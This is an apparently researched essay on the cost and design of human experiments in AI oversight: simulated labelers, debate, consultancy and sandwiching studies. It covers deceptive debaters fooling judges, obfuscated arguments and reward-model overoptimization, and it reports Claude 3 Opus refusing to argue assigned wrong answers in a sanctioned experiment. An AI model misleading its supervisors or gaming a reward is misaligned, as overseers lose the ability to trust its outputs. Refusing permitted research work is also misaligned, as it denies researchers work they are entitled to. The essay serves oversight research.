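Scripted teachers need a true score, and a helpful answer to a question doesn't have one. By 2023, language models could supply the judgments. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), from Stanford and the University of Toronto, asked models such as GPT-4 to choose between two answers to the same instruction. They also hired 16 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, at a median of $21 an hour. The table compares the simulated labelers with the human ones. The prices for simulated labels follow from the reported rates of $6 per 1,000 training labels and $12 per 1,000 evaluation labels.

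| Task | Human labelers | Simulated labelers |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 training labels | $3,000 | $60 |
| Evaluating one model on 805 instructions | $242 | $10 |
| Evaluating 50 models | $12,100 | $480 |

Simulated training labels cost about a fiftieth as much as human ones, but a university could afford the human labels. Dubois and colleagues paid for some to check their simulator. The saving matters more to a group that wants to try dozens of variations and evaluate each one.

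Making the simulated labels realistic was harder than making them cheap. The simulated labelers that Dubois and colleagues used for evaluation matched the majority view of three people 65 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for another person. A single GPT-4 labeler could match it slightly more often, but training on its labels didn't reproduce an important failure that Stiennon and colleagues had seen with human labels. When a model trains for too long against an imperfect reward model, it finds answers that the reward model overrates, and the true quality falls. Dubois and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was too consistent. When they created 13 labelers from different models and instructions and reversed a quarter of the training labels at random, the decline in quality appeared again.

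With these changes, simulation ranked 11 systems almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. It was less useful for training a model that people would like. The best method, trained on human labels, beat a reference model in 55 percent of human comparisons. The same method trained on the noisy simulated labels won 43 percent, no better than the 44 percent the model won before this training.

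### A competition with human judges

The MineRL BASALT competition used Minecraft, a video game in which players can build almost anything, because many of its goals are hard to score automatically. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes four tasks: finding a cave, making a scenic waterfall, penning animals in a village and building a village house. Contractors watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and chose the better one. A rating system turned these choices into scores, and the organizers had to collect thousands of comparisons before the ranking was stable.

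*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) let entrants use any kind of feedback that contractors could give after less than 30 minutes of instruction. The organizers also allowed ten hours of live human feedback when they retrained the leading entries. But none of the top three teams trained its agent on human preference labels. The winners combined hand-written rules with about 82,000 images labeled by people, and the runners-up relied on recorded demonstrations. The third-placed team had planned to learn from preferences but ran out of time, so it generated the labels automatically. Its program labeled human play as better than the agent's play, and later clips as better than earlier ones. The reward model predicted these labels with over 80 percent accuracy, but the agent didn't visibly improve, and the team left the reward model out of its entry.

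About 300 people registered for BASALT, and ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks. A sister competition, which used Minecraft tasks with automatic rewards, attracted more participants and entries. BASALT entrants didn't have to pay for the final judging, so its cost can't explain the difference. The lack of an instant score may have put people off, since it makes progress hard to measure during development.

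*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023) reports that the competition's organizers kept human judges in 2022. *BEDD* (2023) turned the competition's evaluations and demonstrations into a dataset for other researchers.

### What a simulated labeler leaves out

Simulated labelers are good for comparing learning algorithms. They are much less informative about whether people can supervise a system, because the researcher has to decide in advance what the labeler knows and how it fails.

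A scripted teacher computes its labels from the true reward, so there is never work it can't judge, but it also can't detect that the reward itself is wrong. PEBBLE found that a simulated walker could get the maximum score while using only one leg. A scripted teacher would have rated this gait highly, because its labels come from the same score. A person taught the walker to use both legs with only 200 comparisons.

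Random mistakes are also easier to handle than mistakes people tend to share. If three labelers each make independent errors 10 percent of the time, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. If they all favor copied sentences, adding more labelers who share that preference does not correct the error. B-Pref's short-sighted teacher has a systematic bias, but the researchers had to choose it. An experiment with people can reveal a bias that nobody expected, as happened with the copied summaries.

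Language models have their own biases as labelers. Dubois and colleagues found that simulated labelers preferred the answer shown first and answers written by the same model that was judging. They also assumed a labeler "much more powerful" than the model in training. GPT-4 was judging a model with 7 billion parameters, whereas in scalable oversight the judge is weaker than the model it supervises. Researchers can use a weaker model as the judge, as later debate studies do, but the result then describes that model's ability to supervise, which may differ from a person's.

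These prices and agreement rates are out of date, since GPT-4 is now several generations old. Feedback from language models has also become a routine part of training as well as a research tool. A developer training the most capable model still has no stronger one to use as the labeler, a limit that Dubois and colleagues acknowledged in 2023. Human labels also remain useful for checking assumptions about how people choose. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* tested the theory behind the Bradley-Terry formula on about 177,000 human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had released, which avoided the cost of collecting new ones.

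## Debates in which people play every part

In 2019 nothing could replace a human debater the way a short script can replace a person who compares two video clips. Irving and Askell therefore proposed, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, that two people play the AI systems while a third judges. Researchers who study how people use computers have a similar technique, called "Wizard of Oz", in which a person secretly plays the machine, but in the debate experiments the substitution would not be hidden.

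The main unknown was how well people would judge debates. Irving and Askell suspected that debate amplifies a judge's existing strengths and biases. A careful judge could reach answers they would never have found alone, but a biased judge would reward debaters for playing to the bias. Only experiments with people could show which kind of judge most people are.

The experimenters wanted each experiment to establish whether the best way to win a debate is to tell the truth. Counting honest wins isn't enough, since an honest debater may win only because the opponent is a poor liar. Debaters therefore have to practice before the experimenters test the judges, and a new task may require new debaters or more practice. Questions are also hard to choose, because the experimenter has to know the right answer, the wrong one has to look plausible, and the full argument has to be too long to fit into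 the debate.

### A cat, a dog and a misunderstood question

OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018) introduced the first version, a game that the public could play on a website. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that is hidden from the judge. One debater truthfully names the animal and the other lies. They can draw rectangles on the photograph and make claims about what is inside them ("here's a long, floppy ear"), but the judge sees only the rectangles. At the end, each debater may reveal a single pixel, which is the only evidence they can't lie about.

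In informal play, the honest debater won most of the time by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller regions, until one pixel was enough to expose the lie. Irving and Askell didn't trust this result. A judge could bypass the debate and catch the liar by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, since people find it harder to invent a picture than to describe a real one, but an AI system might not.

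They also held a few informal debates on theoretical computer science among people at OpenAI. One was about whether the problem classes P and BPP are probably equal, that is, whether computers gain much from being able to flip coins. A layperson sat in but said very little while the debaters wrote. The honest debater never noticed that the layperson had misunderstood the question, and the dishonest debater won.

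In the next debate, about how fast quantum computers can solve a standard logic problem, the judge could comment and ask questions throughout. Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia, and everything else they wrote could be false. The judge picked the honest debater, as did several people who read the transcript afterward. In another debate, which took many hours, the players could take back moves to produce the best possible transcript. These trials used colleagues as experts, which avoided the difficulty of finding and paying expert debaters, but the trials were too few and too informal to count as data.

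### Physics debates at OpenAI

OpenAI soon tried the idea more seriously. *Writeup* (2020), by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the work of a team there in the second half of 2019. Four researchers, including Irving, ran the project, and contractors took part in the debates. The researchers first planned to show finished transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk and compare the workers' accuracy with two baselines: their guesses before reading anything, and their answers after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong.

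The team soon dropped this plan, worried that even Mechanical Turk workers screened for quality would rush through the task. But debates remained unreliable even when smart, motivated judges questioned the debaters and spent about an hour on the case.

Barnes and colleagues decided to fix the rules before collecting more judgments, and tested changes mostly among themselves. They wanted judges to be right more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. A target this high is quick to check, because judges whose true accuracy is only 70 percent have less than a 3 percent chance of getting ten debates in a row right. Failures therefore appear early, before anyone has to pay for hundreds of judgments.

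Most of the questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team had also tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read, but preferred physics because the judge then has to cope with unfamiliar concepts as well as missing information.

Each fix to the rules exposed another problem. In free-form debates, the dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed the subject. The team therefore made debaters break their arguments into short claims. The debaters picked one disputed claim to argue about in the next round, and repeated this until the judge had only a small question to decide.

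Short claims turned out to be ambiguous. In a debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside, the dishonest debater argued that the iceberg's "displacement" increases when the air escapes, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice with its air. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but that doesn't imply a spill. An increase for the ice and air together would imply one, but no such increase occurs. The debater switched between the two meanings depending on which part of the argument the opponent attacked.

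The team's answer was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent saved at an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know how the argument developed later, so it can't adjust its definitions to suit. This is simple with software but awkward with people, who could approximate it by going back and replaying the debate whenever someone changed an answer. Another option, which the team hadn't tested, was to have two people on each side, with one of them out of the room, which would raise the number of participants from three to five.

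The last problem, which Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*, had no fix. A dishonest debater might present an argument with 100 steps, one of them wrong, without either side knowing which one. The honest debater can be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to point to the mistake. A judge who checks five steps at random has a 5 percent chance of finding it. Honest arguments can be just as long, and a dishonest opponent can claim that they also contain a mistake.

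As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build such an argument for every physics question they had studied. Honest arguments were also fragile. Two that they mapped out already had about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument filled in. A judge who is 99 percent sure of each of 30 independent steps can be only 74 percent sure that all of them are right.

This result shifted the researchers' interest to the question of when people can trust what a model has learned from data, without checking each answer through a debate. They thought machine-learning experiments or theory would probably answer this better than human experiments. OpenAI could afford contractors and had used them for months, so wages don't explain why these researchers turned to other methods.

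Ought (2020), an AI safety organization, tested the related idea that a group can solve a hard problem even if each member sees only a small piece of it. Participants evaluated short, structured arguments for claims about movie reviews. When they saw only the main claim, they did no better than chance at judging whether it was true. They did better when the argument was split into one or two levels of smaller steps. But participants' judgments varied so much that the results depended on how Ought combined them. Such variation makes human experiments more expensive, because several people have to judge each step.

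### Two null results from New York University

University researchers published larger experiments in 2022. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used short stories of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction, with questions from QuALITY, a new collection of hard reading-comprehension questions. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a tempting wrong one. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three quotations from the story.

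The judges had 90 seconds to look at the story and choose an answer. Some had only the story, some also had the quotations, and some had the story, the quotations and the arguments. Judges were right 63 to 70 percent of the time with the story alone, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. With quotations, accuracy rose to 72 to 74 percent. With the arguments added, it was 68 to 72 percent, so the arguments didn't help and may have hurt slightly.

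Three people judged each question in each condition, giving about 4,400 judgments per condition for the questions in the released dataset. By the earlier sample-size formula, about 3,550 per condition would be enough to detect a difference between 73 and 70 percent if all the judgments were independent. They weren't fully independent, because 194 people made all of them, but the study would probably still have detected a large benefit from the arguments.

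Parrish and colleagues report enough about pay to calculate most of what they spent. They hired 14 writers through Upwork and paid them $18 per story plus an average bonus of $7.43, or about $21 an hour. The bonus depended on how many judges a writer persuaded, and was five times as high for persuading them of a wrong answer as of a right one. Judges on Mechanical Turk received 15 cents per question and another 40 cents if they were right, an average of about 43 cents at 70 percent accuracy. A separate group of judges tested the time limits and determined the writers' bonuses.

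| Item | Basis for the estimate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | 112 stories, two writers each, $25.43 per writer | $5,700 |
| Main judges | 13,248 judgments at 43 cents | $5,700 |
| Judges for bonuses and time limits | 7,360 to 22,080 judgments at 43 cents | $3,200 to $9,500 |
| Screening of writers and judges | Payments for qualification tests | $3,000 |
| Total | | $17,600 to $23,900 |

The range for the second group of judges depends on whether five people rated each question once or in all three conditions. The released dataset also leaves out some stories, and if all 14 writers completed the maximum of 26 each, the total could have reached about $37,000 before Amazon's fees. That is half the research money in one of OpenAI's later student grants. The team, from New York University and Stony Brook University, had support from the National Science Foundation, Eric and Wendy Schmidt,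 Samsung and Apple.

One possible reason for the null result was that the two writers never answered each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of counterarguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They hired new writers on Upwork (ten according to the main text, 12 according to the appendix), who earned about $20 an hour. Of 144 people who applied to be judges, the researchers hired 32 for a pilot and kept the better-performing half for the main experiment.

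This time judges had up to five minutes for each decision and could abstain. In the first version of the task, the payments made abstaining worthwhile for anyone less than 60 percent sure. Judges with only the story and quotations were right 75 percent of the time and wrong 18 percent. Those who also read arguments and counterarguments were right 72 percent of the time and wrong 21 percent. Judges abstained on the rest. When the researchers raised the threshold to 75 percent, judges were right 67 percent of the time without arguments and 65 percent with them, and wrong just under 14 percent of the time in both conditions. None of the differences between the two conditions was statistically significant.

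Poor writing was probably not the cause. The researchers rated the arguments for four stories, with average scores between 7.1 and 7.9 out of 10, and most of the counterarguments responded to the other side. But the study had only 16 judges, so it could have missed a small effect in either direction.

The two studies are strong evidence against the simplest version of the cost explanation, that academic groups could not afford human experiments. A university group paid people to write and judge thousands of arguments, found no benefit, and could still afford a second study. The null results may have discouraged other groups more than the cost did, although Parrish and colleagues suggested that debate might still help with highly technical questions.

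### The debate team and the hidden stories

The NYU group changed the design for its third attempt, the 2023 study in which Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy. The stories again came from QuALITY, but the judge could no longer open them and learned about them only from the debaters. In each turn of up to 750 characters, a debater could quote up to 250 characters of the story. Verified quotations appeared in yellow, so the judge knew the words were in the story but not whether the debater was using them fairly.

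Creating this information asymmetry is much cheaper than hiring experts, because any good reader who has finished the story knows far more about it than the judge. But the debaters' only advantage is knowing more facts. A physicist also has concepts and habits of reasoning that a layperson lacks, which is why OpenAI's team had preferred physics questions.

A session began with the judge stating how likely each answer was. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, and afterward took turns. The judge could ask questions, demand quotations and update the probabilities after each round, and decided when to stop. The final score was:

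Judge's score = log₂(p) − 0.05 × t

Here p is the probability the judge finally assigned to the right answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Because of the logarithm, judges score best on average by reporting their true beliefs, and the second term discourages long sessions. A judge who continues twice and finishes 90 percent sure of the right answer scores −0.25. The same confidence in the wrong answer scores −3.42. Stopping immediately at 50 percent scores −1.

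The scores determined a judge's place on a leaderboard but not their hourly pay, and Bowman summed up the rewards as "cookies and praise". Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions, including some in which GPT-4 played the role of the debaters.

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
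| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

Debates between people were the only condition in which the average judge did better than they would have by giving up at the start. In the other three conditions, confident mistakes and the penalty for extra rounds outweighed the benefit of usually being right. Debates also needed less evidence, with debaters revealing 3.5 percent of a story on average, compared with 5.8 percent for human consultants.

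Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40 percent of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong answer, the judge had failed to get crucial evidence out of a dishonest consultant, evidence that an opponent would have had every reason to supply. In 46 percent of the debates that the judge got wrong, the honest debater hadn't made good use of important evidence, and in 25 percent the judge had stopped after one round. The team expected more practice to reduce both problems. The best judges had little room to improve, however. Two of them were right in all 36 of the debates they judged, and the team estimated that the highest achievable accuracy for the whole set was about 92.5 percent, because some questions were ambiguous or had doubtful answers.

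GPT-4 was a poor substitute for the students. In its debates, 35 percent of the quoted text repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3 percent when people debated. It was also unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right 87 percent of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74 percent of the time when it argued for the right one. Judges were about as accurate with GPT-4 consultants as with GPT-4 debaters, so the difference between debate and consultancy disappeared. A group that used the best model available in 2023 instead of human debaters would have saved most of the wages, but could easily have concluded that debate doesn't work.

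The positive result is compatible with the two earlier null results because the studies made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a judge who already has quotations and some access to the story. Michael and colleagues tested whether judges do better with two opposed debaters than with one adviser who is dishonest half the time, a setup called consultancy. They had no condition in which judges saw the quotations without arguments, so debate could beat consultancy and still add little to well-chosen evidence.

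They suggest three reasons why debate did better this time: debates could continue as long as the judge wanted, judges could ask questions, and judges couldn't skim the story instead. All three changed at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Obfuscated arguments caused little trouble, perhaps because debaters could settle many disputes with a quotation.

### Money, debaters and months

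The 163 sessions with GPT-4 needed only one person, the judge. Assuming each session took an hour and the judge earned $20 an hour, including them raises the earlier estimate of the participants' wages from about $13,000 to about $16,300.

Bowman recalled that the students came in for "several hours a week for several months", which allows a second estimate. If each of the 13 participants from outside the research team worked four hours a week for 16 weeks at the same assumed rate, their wages would total $16,600. At six hours a week for 26 weeks, the total would be $40,600. The longer schedule leaves more time for reading stories and for the group's meetings about debates that had gone wrong. Either amount is modest for a project with seven authors.

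Skilled debaters were not especially hard to find. Bowman called the debate team "the easy one to hire" and said the students were excited about the work. He thought law students would have done just as well. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a later talk about the same experiments, reports that half the debate team was hired. Hiring that many students limits how often one university could run such a study, but other universities have their own debate teams and law schools.

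Michael and colleagues attribute their uneven data to "practical limits on engineering capacity, annotator availability, and researcher foresight", which is the clearest evidence of what the project lacked. Money could have eased the first two limits, but it would have done less about the limited foresight that led the team to add both the consultancy comparison and the GPT-4 debaters after data collection had begun.

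The same was true of the whole series of experiments. Researchers at OpenAI learned from a lost debate that judges need to ask questions, and the NYU group learned from two null results that short written arguments weren't enough. With more money, a group could have tested several sets of rules at once, but researchers would still have had to devise them. Apart from the GPT-4 condition, nothing in the 2023 study depended on new AI technology. With the questions, the software and a reason to expect a result, a university could have run something similar in 2019 for about the same wages.

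Cost could matter more for the next step, training AI systems through debate instead of only testing whether debate helps a judge. *Empirical Progress on Debate* predicted that this would need as much investment as companies already make in training models on human feedback, and suggested that organizations with a lot of people and computing power might be best placed to do it.

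## Sandwiching experiments and the limits set by the models

A sandwiching experiment tests whether non-experts can supervise a real model that is better at the task than they are. People can play both sides of a debate, but they can't take the model's place in a sandwiching experiment. Cotra's 2021 proposal therefore required a model capable enough to be worth supervising, which researchers couldn't get by hiring people.

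### Two groups of people and a model between them

Cotra's main example was GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. It had learned from a huge amount of text about illness and treatment, so it could plausibly give better health advice than strangers on the internet. But it had been trained to continue text, and a plausible continuation of a health question may be a stranger's bad answer. Cotra wanted to know how people who understood less about medicine than GPT-3 could get the best advice it could give.

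In her version, an experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers choose a task without a simple automatic score, and a model that could probably do it better than one group of people but worse than another.
2. Experts demonstrate the task and rate the model's attempts. The researchers train the model on this material, and the result becomes the benchmark.
3. Non-experts supervise the original model without any help from the experts. They can use whatever tools the researchers devise, such as a second model that explains technical terms, or a procedure that splits the problem among many people.
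4. The researchers compare the two trained models. If the non-experts' model is worse, they change the method and repeat the third step.

For example, people who can't program might supervise a model that writes code, or people who barely know French might supervise a model that translates it. Cotra also wanted evidence that the human work wouldn't have to grow much if the model were 10 or 100 times larger.

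Bowman and colleagues later described the repetition as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep adjusting the model until they are convinced it works, and the experts check it only after that. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the method and start again. The aim is a method that works on the first attempt, because nobody will be able to check a system that is better than every expert.

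In the comments on Cotra's essay, one reader doubted that experiments would be enough. The reader gave the example of a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract and knows what it should achieve, but can't check the lawyer's work. Businesses have had this problem for centuries, with plenty of money at stake, and the reader thought they still had no good solution. If the reader was right, the field needed new ideas more than funding. Cotra accepted that the problem might require conceptual progress, but thought attempts at sandwiching could help produce it.

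### The price of the expert benchmark

Cotra gave no budget for any of this. She mentioned the price of an experiment only once, in a footnote, where she wrote that fine-tuning a large model (training an existing model a little further) is orders of magnitude cheaper than training one from scratch.

OpenAI's summarization work allows a rough estimate of what the human labor would cost. At the speed of Stiennon and colleagues' labelers, 8,000 comparisons take about 250 to 620 hours. At an illustrative $100 an hour, experts would cost $25,000 to $62,000 for the benchmark in the second step. Non-experts at $16 an hour would cost $4,000 to $10,000 each time the researchers repeated the third step. Four rounds of the third step would bring the total to between $41,000 and $102,000, about 60 percent of it for the experts.

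That is a lot for a student but feasible for a group with a grant of several hundred thousand dollars. Researchers could also hire one kind of person instead of two. Another reader of Cotra's essay suggested taking people who can do the task and either giving them too little time or withholding some of the relevant facts.

Cotra thought two kinds of researcher could start immediately: the head of a university lab able to fine-tune a freely available model such as Google's T5, and a senior researcher at a technology company who was free to choose projects. She thought the shortage of organizations offering such jobs was "a big bottleneck". She advised starting with a model of well over a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and said that larger was better. She also warned that models might not yet be good enough to help people evaluate difficult work,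 in which case she advised continuing with simpler human-feedback projects until better models arrived.

Cotra worked for Open Philanthropy, but she wrote in her essay that the organization was not seeking applications for this work. An academic persuaded by the essay in spring 2021 would have had to look elsewhere for funding until Open Philanthropy issued its request for proposals later that year.

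### Ten participants and an unpublished model

Bowman and colleagues published the first test of the proposal in November 2022. They simplified it by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by using questions with known answers in place of the experts.

Half of the participants worked on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other half answered questions about the QuALITY stories. Participants had only five minutes per question, not enough to read the story, so they had to rely on the model to find the relevant passages. The time limit turned good readers into non-experts, much as Cotra's reader had suggested.

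Surge AI, a data-labeling company, recruited five people for each task and paid them at least $20 an hour. Each person answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it. They could clear the conversation at any time, which let them ask the same thing again without the earlier answer in the model's context.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY with a five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
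| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best of 20 reasoned attempts | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone. On MMLU, they found it useful to ask the model for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, or to test each option as a separate true-or-false question. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and looked them up in the story. But confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. When the combined vote had the highest confidence the scale allowed, it was wrong 19 percent of the time on MMLU and 12 percent on QuALITY.

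The results exclude two participants, one who scored 84 percent on MMLU working alone and one who scored 89 percent on QuALITY working alone. Both beat the model, so they did not qualify as the non-experts the design required. Excluding them fits the design, but it also removes the people the model was least likely to help.

The participants' total wages were low. The time limit caps the QuALITY work at 83 hours, or about $1,700 at $20 an hour. If the MMLU questions took ten minutes each on average, they would add 167 hours and $3,300, for a total of roughly $5,000 before Surge's fee and pay for any extra time participants spent writing notes.

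Because the answers were already known, the team didn't need the expert benchmark, which was the most expensive part of the estimate above, or the expert check at the end of each round. That check would cost about $1,700 if an expert at $100 an hour spent ten minutes on each of 100 answers. But the team couldn't measure how well the model would have done under expert supervision. It also had to use multiple-choice questions with undisputed answers, which are much easier to supervise than open-ended health advice.

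The team also gave up some realism by choice. Participants saw the correct answer after each question so that they could learn which strategies worked. Someone supervising a model on questions that nobody can answer has to judge without that feedback whether a method is reliable.

A university could have paid these participants but could not have downloaded the model, because Anthropic had built it in-house and had not published it. The model had 52 billion parameters and was trained as a helpful assistant. Bowman, a professor at New York University, led the experiment while working at Anthropic. Even this model only tied with the participants on MMLU when the team asked it the questions directly. With a much weaker model, there would have been nothing to supervise on that task, however much the researchers spent on participants.

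### A cheaper experiment with a rented model

*Confirmation bias* reports a follow-up from outside the large AI companies. The researchers recruited 192 people on Prolific and paid each £18.16 for about an hour, or roughly £3,500 in total before fees. The participants questioned GPT-3.5, which anyone could use for a small fee. Each person answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose the questions so that the model was right on exactly three of the four.

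Participants were right 55 percent of the time before talking to the model and 71 percent afterward. They would have scored 75 percent by accepting the model's answer every time. Participants who first read the model's arguments for both answers reached 73 percent, compared with 69 percent for the others.

The researchers also tested whether a participant's way of questioning could improve the model itself, which is closer to Cotra's original aim. They gave GPT-3.5 a participant's conversation as an example to imitate, then asked it 72 new questions. Any participant whose example raised the model's accuracy by ten percentage points would have earned a £6 bonus. No one earned it, though one participant came within a fraction of a point.

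*Confirmation bias* also reanalyzes the data from Bowman and colleagues and suggests a less impressive explanation for their result. On MMLU, participants were less likely to be right when their conversation with the model went beyond one exchange. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

A simple calculation shows how far this strategy could take them. Suppose participants knew 43 percent of the MMLU answers and guessed among four options on the others. They would score 57 percent alone, as they did. If they instead accepted the model's answer whenever they didn't know, and the model was right on 57 percent of those questions, they would score:

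0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 = 0.75

Participants who used the model did score 75 percent. The calculation assumes that people know when they know the answer, and that the model is no worse on the questions they find hard. Both assumptions are generous, but the calculation shows that participants could have reached this score without catching any of the model's mistakes. The same method predicts 72 percent on QuALITY, where participants actually scored 77 percent, perhaps because they could check quotations against the story. Answering the questions they know and using the model's answers for the rest stops helping supervisors once the model can answer every question they can.

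The follow-up cost less in wages than many of the earlier human experiments, and its disappointing result was more informative than the encouraging one from 2022. Similar participants were available on Prolific years earlier, but in 2019 a small research group could not have rented a model that knew more law and medicine than those participants did.

### Code debates with judges who can't program

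By 2024, anyone who could pay could use the best models, but the models might not behave as an experiment required. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* (2024) describes an attempt at New York University to use a real difference in expertise in place of the hidden stories of earlier debates. The judges had never learned to program. They saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output was correct. Language models played all the debaters and consultants.

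The researchers used consultancy partly to check whether the experiment was valid. They wanted to imitate a future system that could easily mislead its supervisors, so a dishonest consultant needed to fool people who knew nothing about programming often. Otherwise, the researchers would learn little about supervising such a system.

They ran two pilots, each with five judges hired through the contractor firm Pareto. Every judge took part in two debates and two consultancies, and all the judges had the same four questions.

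| | First pilot | Second pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the functions | HumanEval, a set of fairly easy programming problems | APPS, at the level of a job interview |
| Debating model | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
| Judges right after debate | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Judges right after consultancy | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

These samples are too small to rank the two methods. A score of eight out of ten is consistent with a true accuracy from 44 to 97 percent, and both mistakes in the first pilot's debates came from the same question. The consultancy result in the second pilot is even weaker evidence. The judges' average confidence was 65.6 percent with honest consultants, 87.5 percent with dishonest ones and 70 percent overall, which implies that only two of the ten consultants argued for the wrong answer.

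The transcripts are better evidence that the models argued badly. One function counted how many sentences in a text began with the word "I", and the input was "Hello world", so the answer was zero. The consultant defending an answer of one appealed to an "abstract evaluative condition" and a metaphorical reading of the code. The judge noticed that the consultant never offered solid evidence. In another session, a consultant claimed that 14 is less than 5.

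Claude 3 Opus caused a different problem by refusing to help if the instructions hinted at misleading anyone, so the researchers had to remove every such hint. On easy questions, it still often refused or switched to defending the right answer. It refused less on harder questions, but the honest debater also made more mistakes on those. The researchers gave the dishonest debater a doctored record of how the program ran so that it could argue about specific values, but this helped only slightly.

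The New York group dropped the project, chiefly because they couldn't get competent arguments for wrong answers on easy questions and because both sides made too many mistakes on hard ones. They did not consider this a failure of debate, and thought the experiment might work at a company with a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Bowman and colleagues had used such a model at Anthropic in 2022. The New York group didn't know how to train or obtain a good enough one. They thought Llama 3, a large model whose parameters anyone can download, might be suitable after further training, but that this would take a fair amount of work.

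Judges' wages had little to do with the decision. If each of the 40 sessions took an hour at $20, judging both pilots cost $800. A much larger budget for judges would not have made the debaters more convincing. Better instructions might have helped, and the researchers admitted that they may not have tried enough of them.

They could have paid programmers to argue instead. At $100 an hour, the 30 hours of programmers' time for one pilot would have cost $3,000. A full-size study with 256 debates and 256 consultancies would have cost about $87,000 in wages for programmers and judges. So the models' limits and the cost of experts are partly connected explanations. Researchers needed a model partly because it was a cheap replacement for expensive debaters, and when the model couldn't do the job, they faced the cost of experts again. But a debate between programmers would not have shown whether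 people can supervise a model.

### Open-weight models by 2026

Anyone can download the parameters of an "open-weight" model, so researchers can retrain it without the developer's cooperation, for example to argue for false answers. By 2026, such models were good enough for many oversight experiments. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used both closed and open-weight models to debate problems in code, logic and math, with weaker models as judges. One model proposed a solution and another criticized it. For comparison, a judge heard only from a model that defended its own solution.

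Criticism raised the judge's accuracy on programming problems by 7.6 percentage points when the debater had 122 billion parameters and the judge had 35 billion, both from the open-weight Qwen3.5 family. The gain was 0.6 points, which could easily be chance, when the debater had 35 billion parameters and the judge had only 4 billion. The weaker judges tended to summarize the arguments instead of checking them, and they made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did check. Elasky and Nakasako had found no meaningful benefit from debate in an earlier study with smaller models, including Qwen3-8B. The two studies differ in more than model size, but together they suggest that debate needs models above a certain level of ability, and that some open-weight models have now reached it.

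This does not settle the difficulty that ended the code debates, because the critic in the 2026 experiments could agree with the proposer. No model had to defend an answer it had judged wrong. One commenter objected that without opposed sides, this was just an elaborate grading system. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their debates were not adversarial. They planned to train models on both cooperative and adversarial debates, but noted that this might be expensive.

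Universities can do some of this training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained debaters on the QuALITY stories and came with public code. In a project led from Fudan University, Zhou, Xi and colleagues ran a sandwiching experiment on software design and retrained an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters (*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, 2026).

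The non-experts in the study wanted a website but couldn't specify it in professional detail, so the system broke the design into small decisions and asked them to choose or rank options. It then wrote a requirements document, which the researchers scored against a hidden list of what the user wanted. When GPT-5 wrote the document, it scored 50 percent after an ordinary conversation and 67 percent after the structured questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved less, from 57 to 62 percent, and scored 60 percent without asking the user anything.

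Zhou and colleagues then trained the open-weight model to ask better questions, reducing its reward whenever a user replied that they didn't care about the question. This penalty alone raised the model's average score only from 52.7 to 53.6 percent. Adding an automated stand-in for the expert's evaluation raised it to 55.9 percent.

Another language model played the users in the main tests and during training. The researchers hired only one non-expert, for ten cases, "due to the resource limit". This supports the cost explanation unusually directly, although the phrase could refer to staff time as well as money. If each case took an hour at $20, ten more participants doing ten cases each would have cost about $2,000. A group that could retrain a 30-billion-parameter model could probably have afforded this, so it seems to have chosen simulated users more for their speed and number than to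 save on wages.

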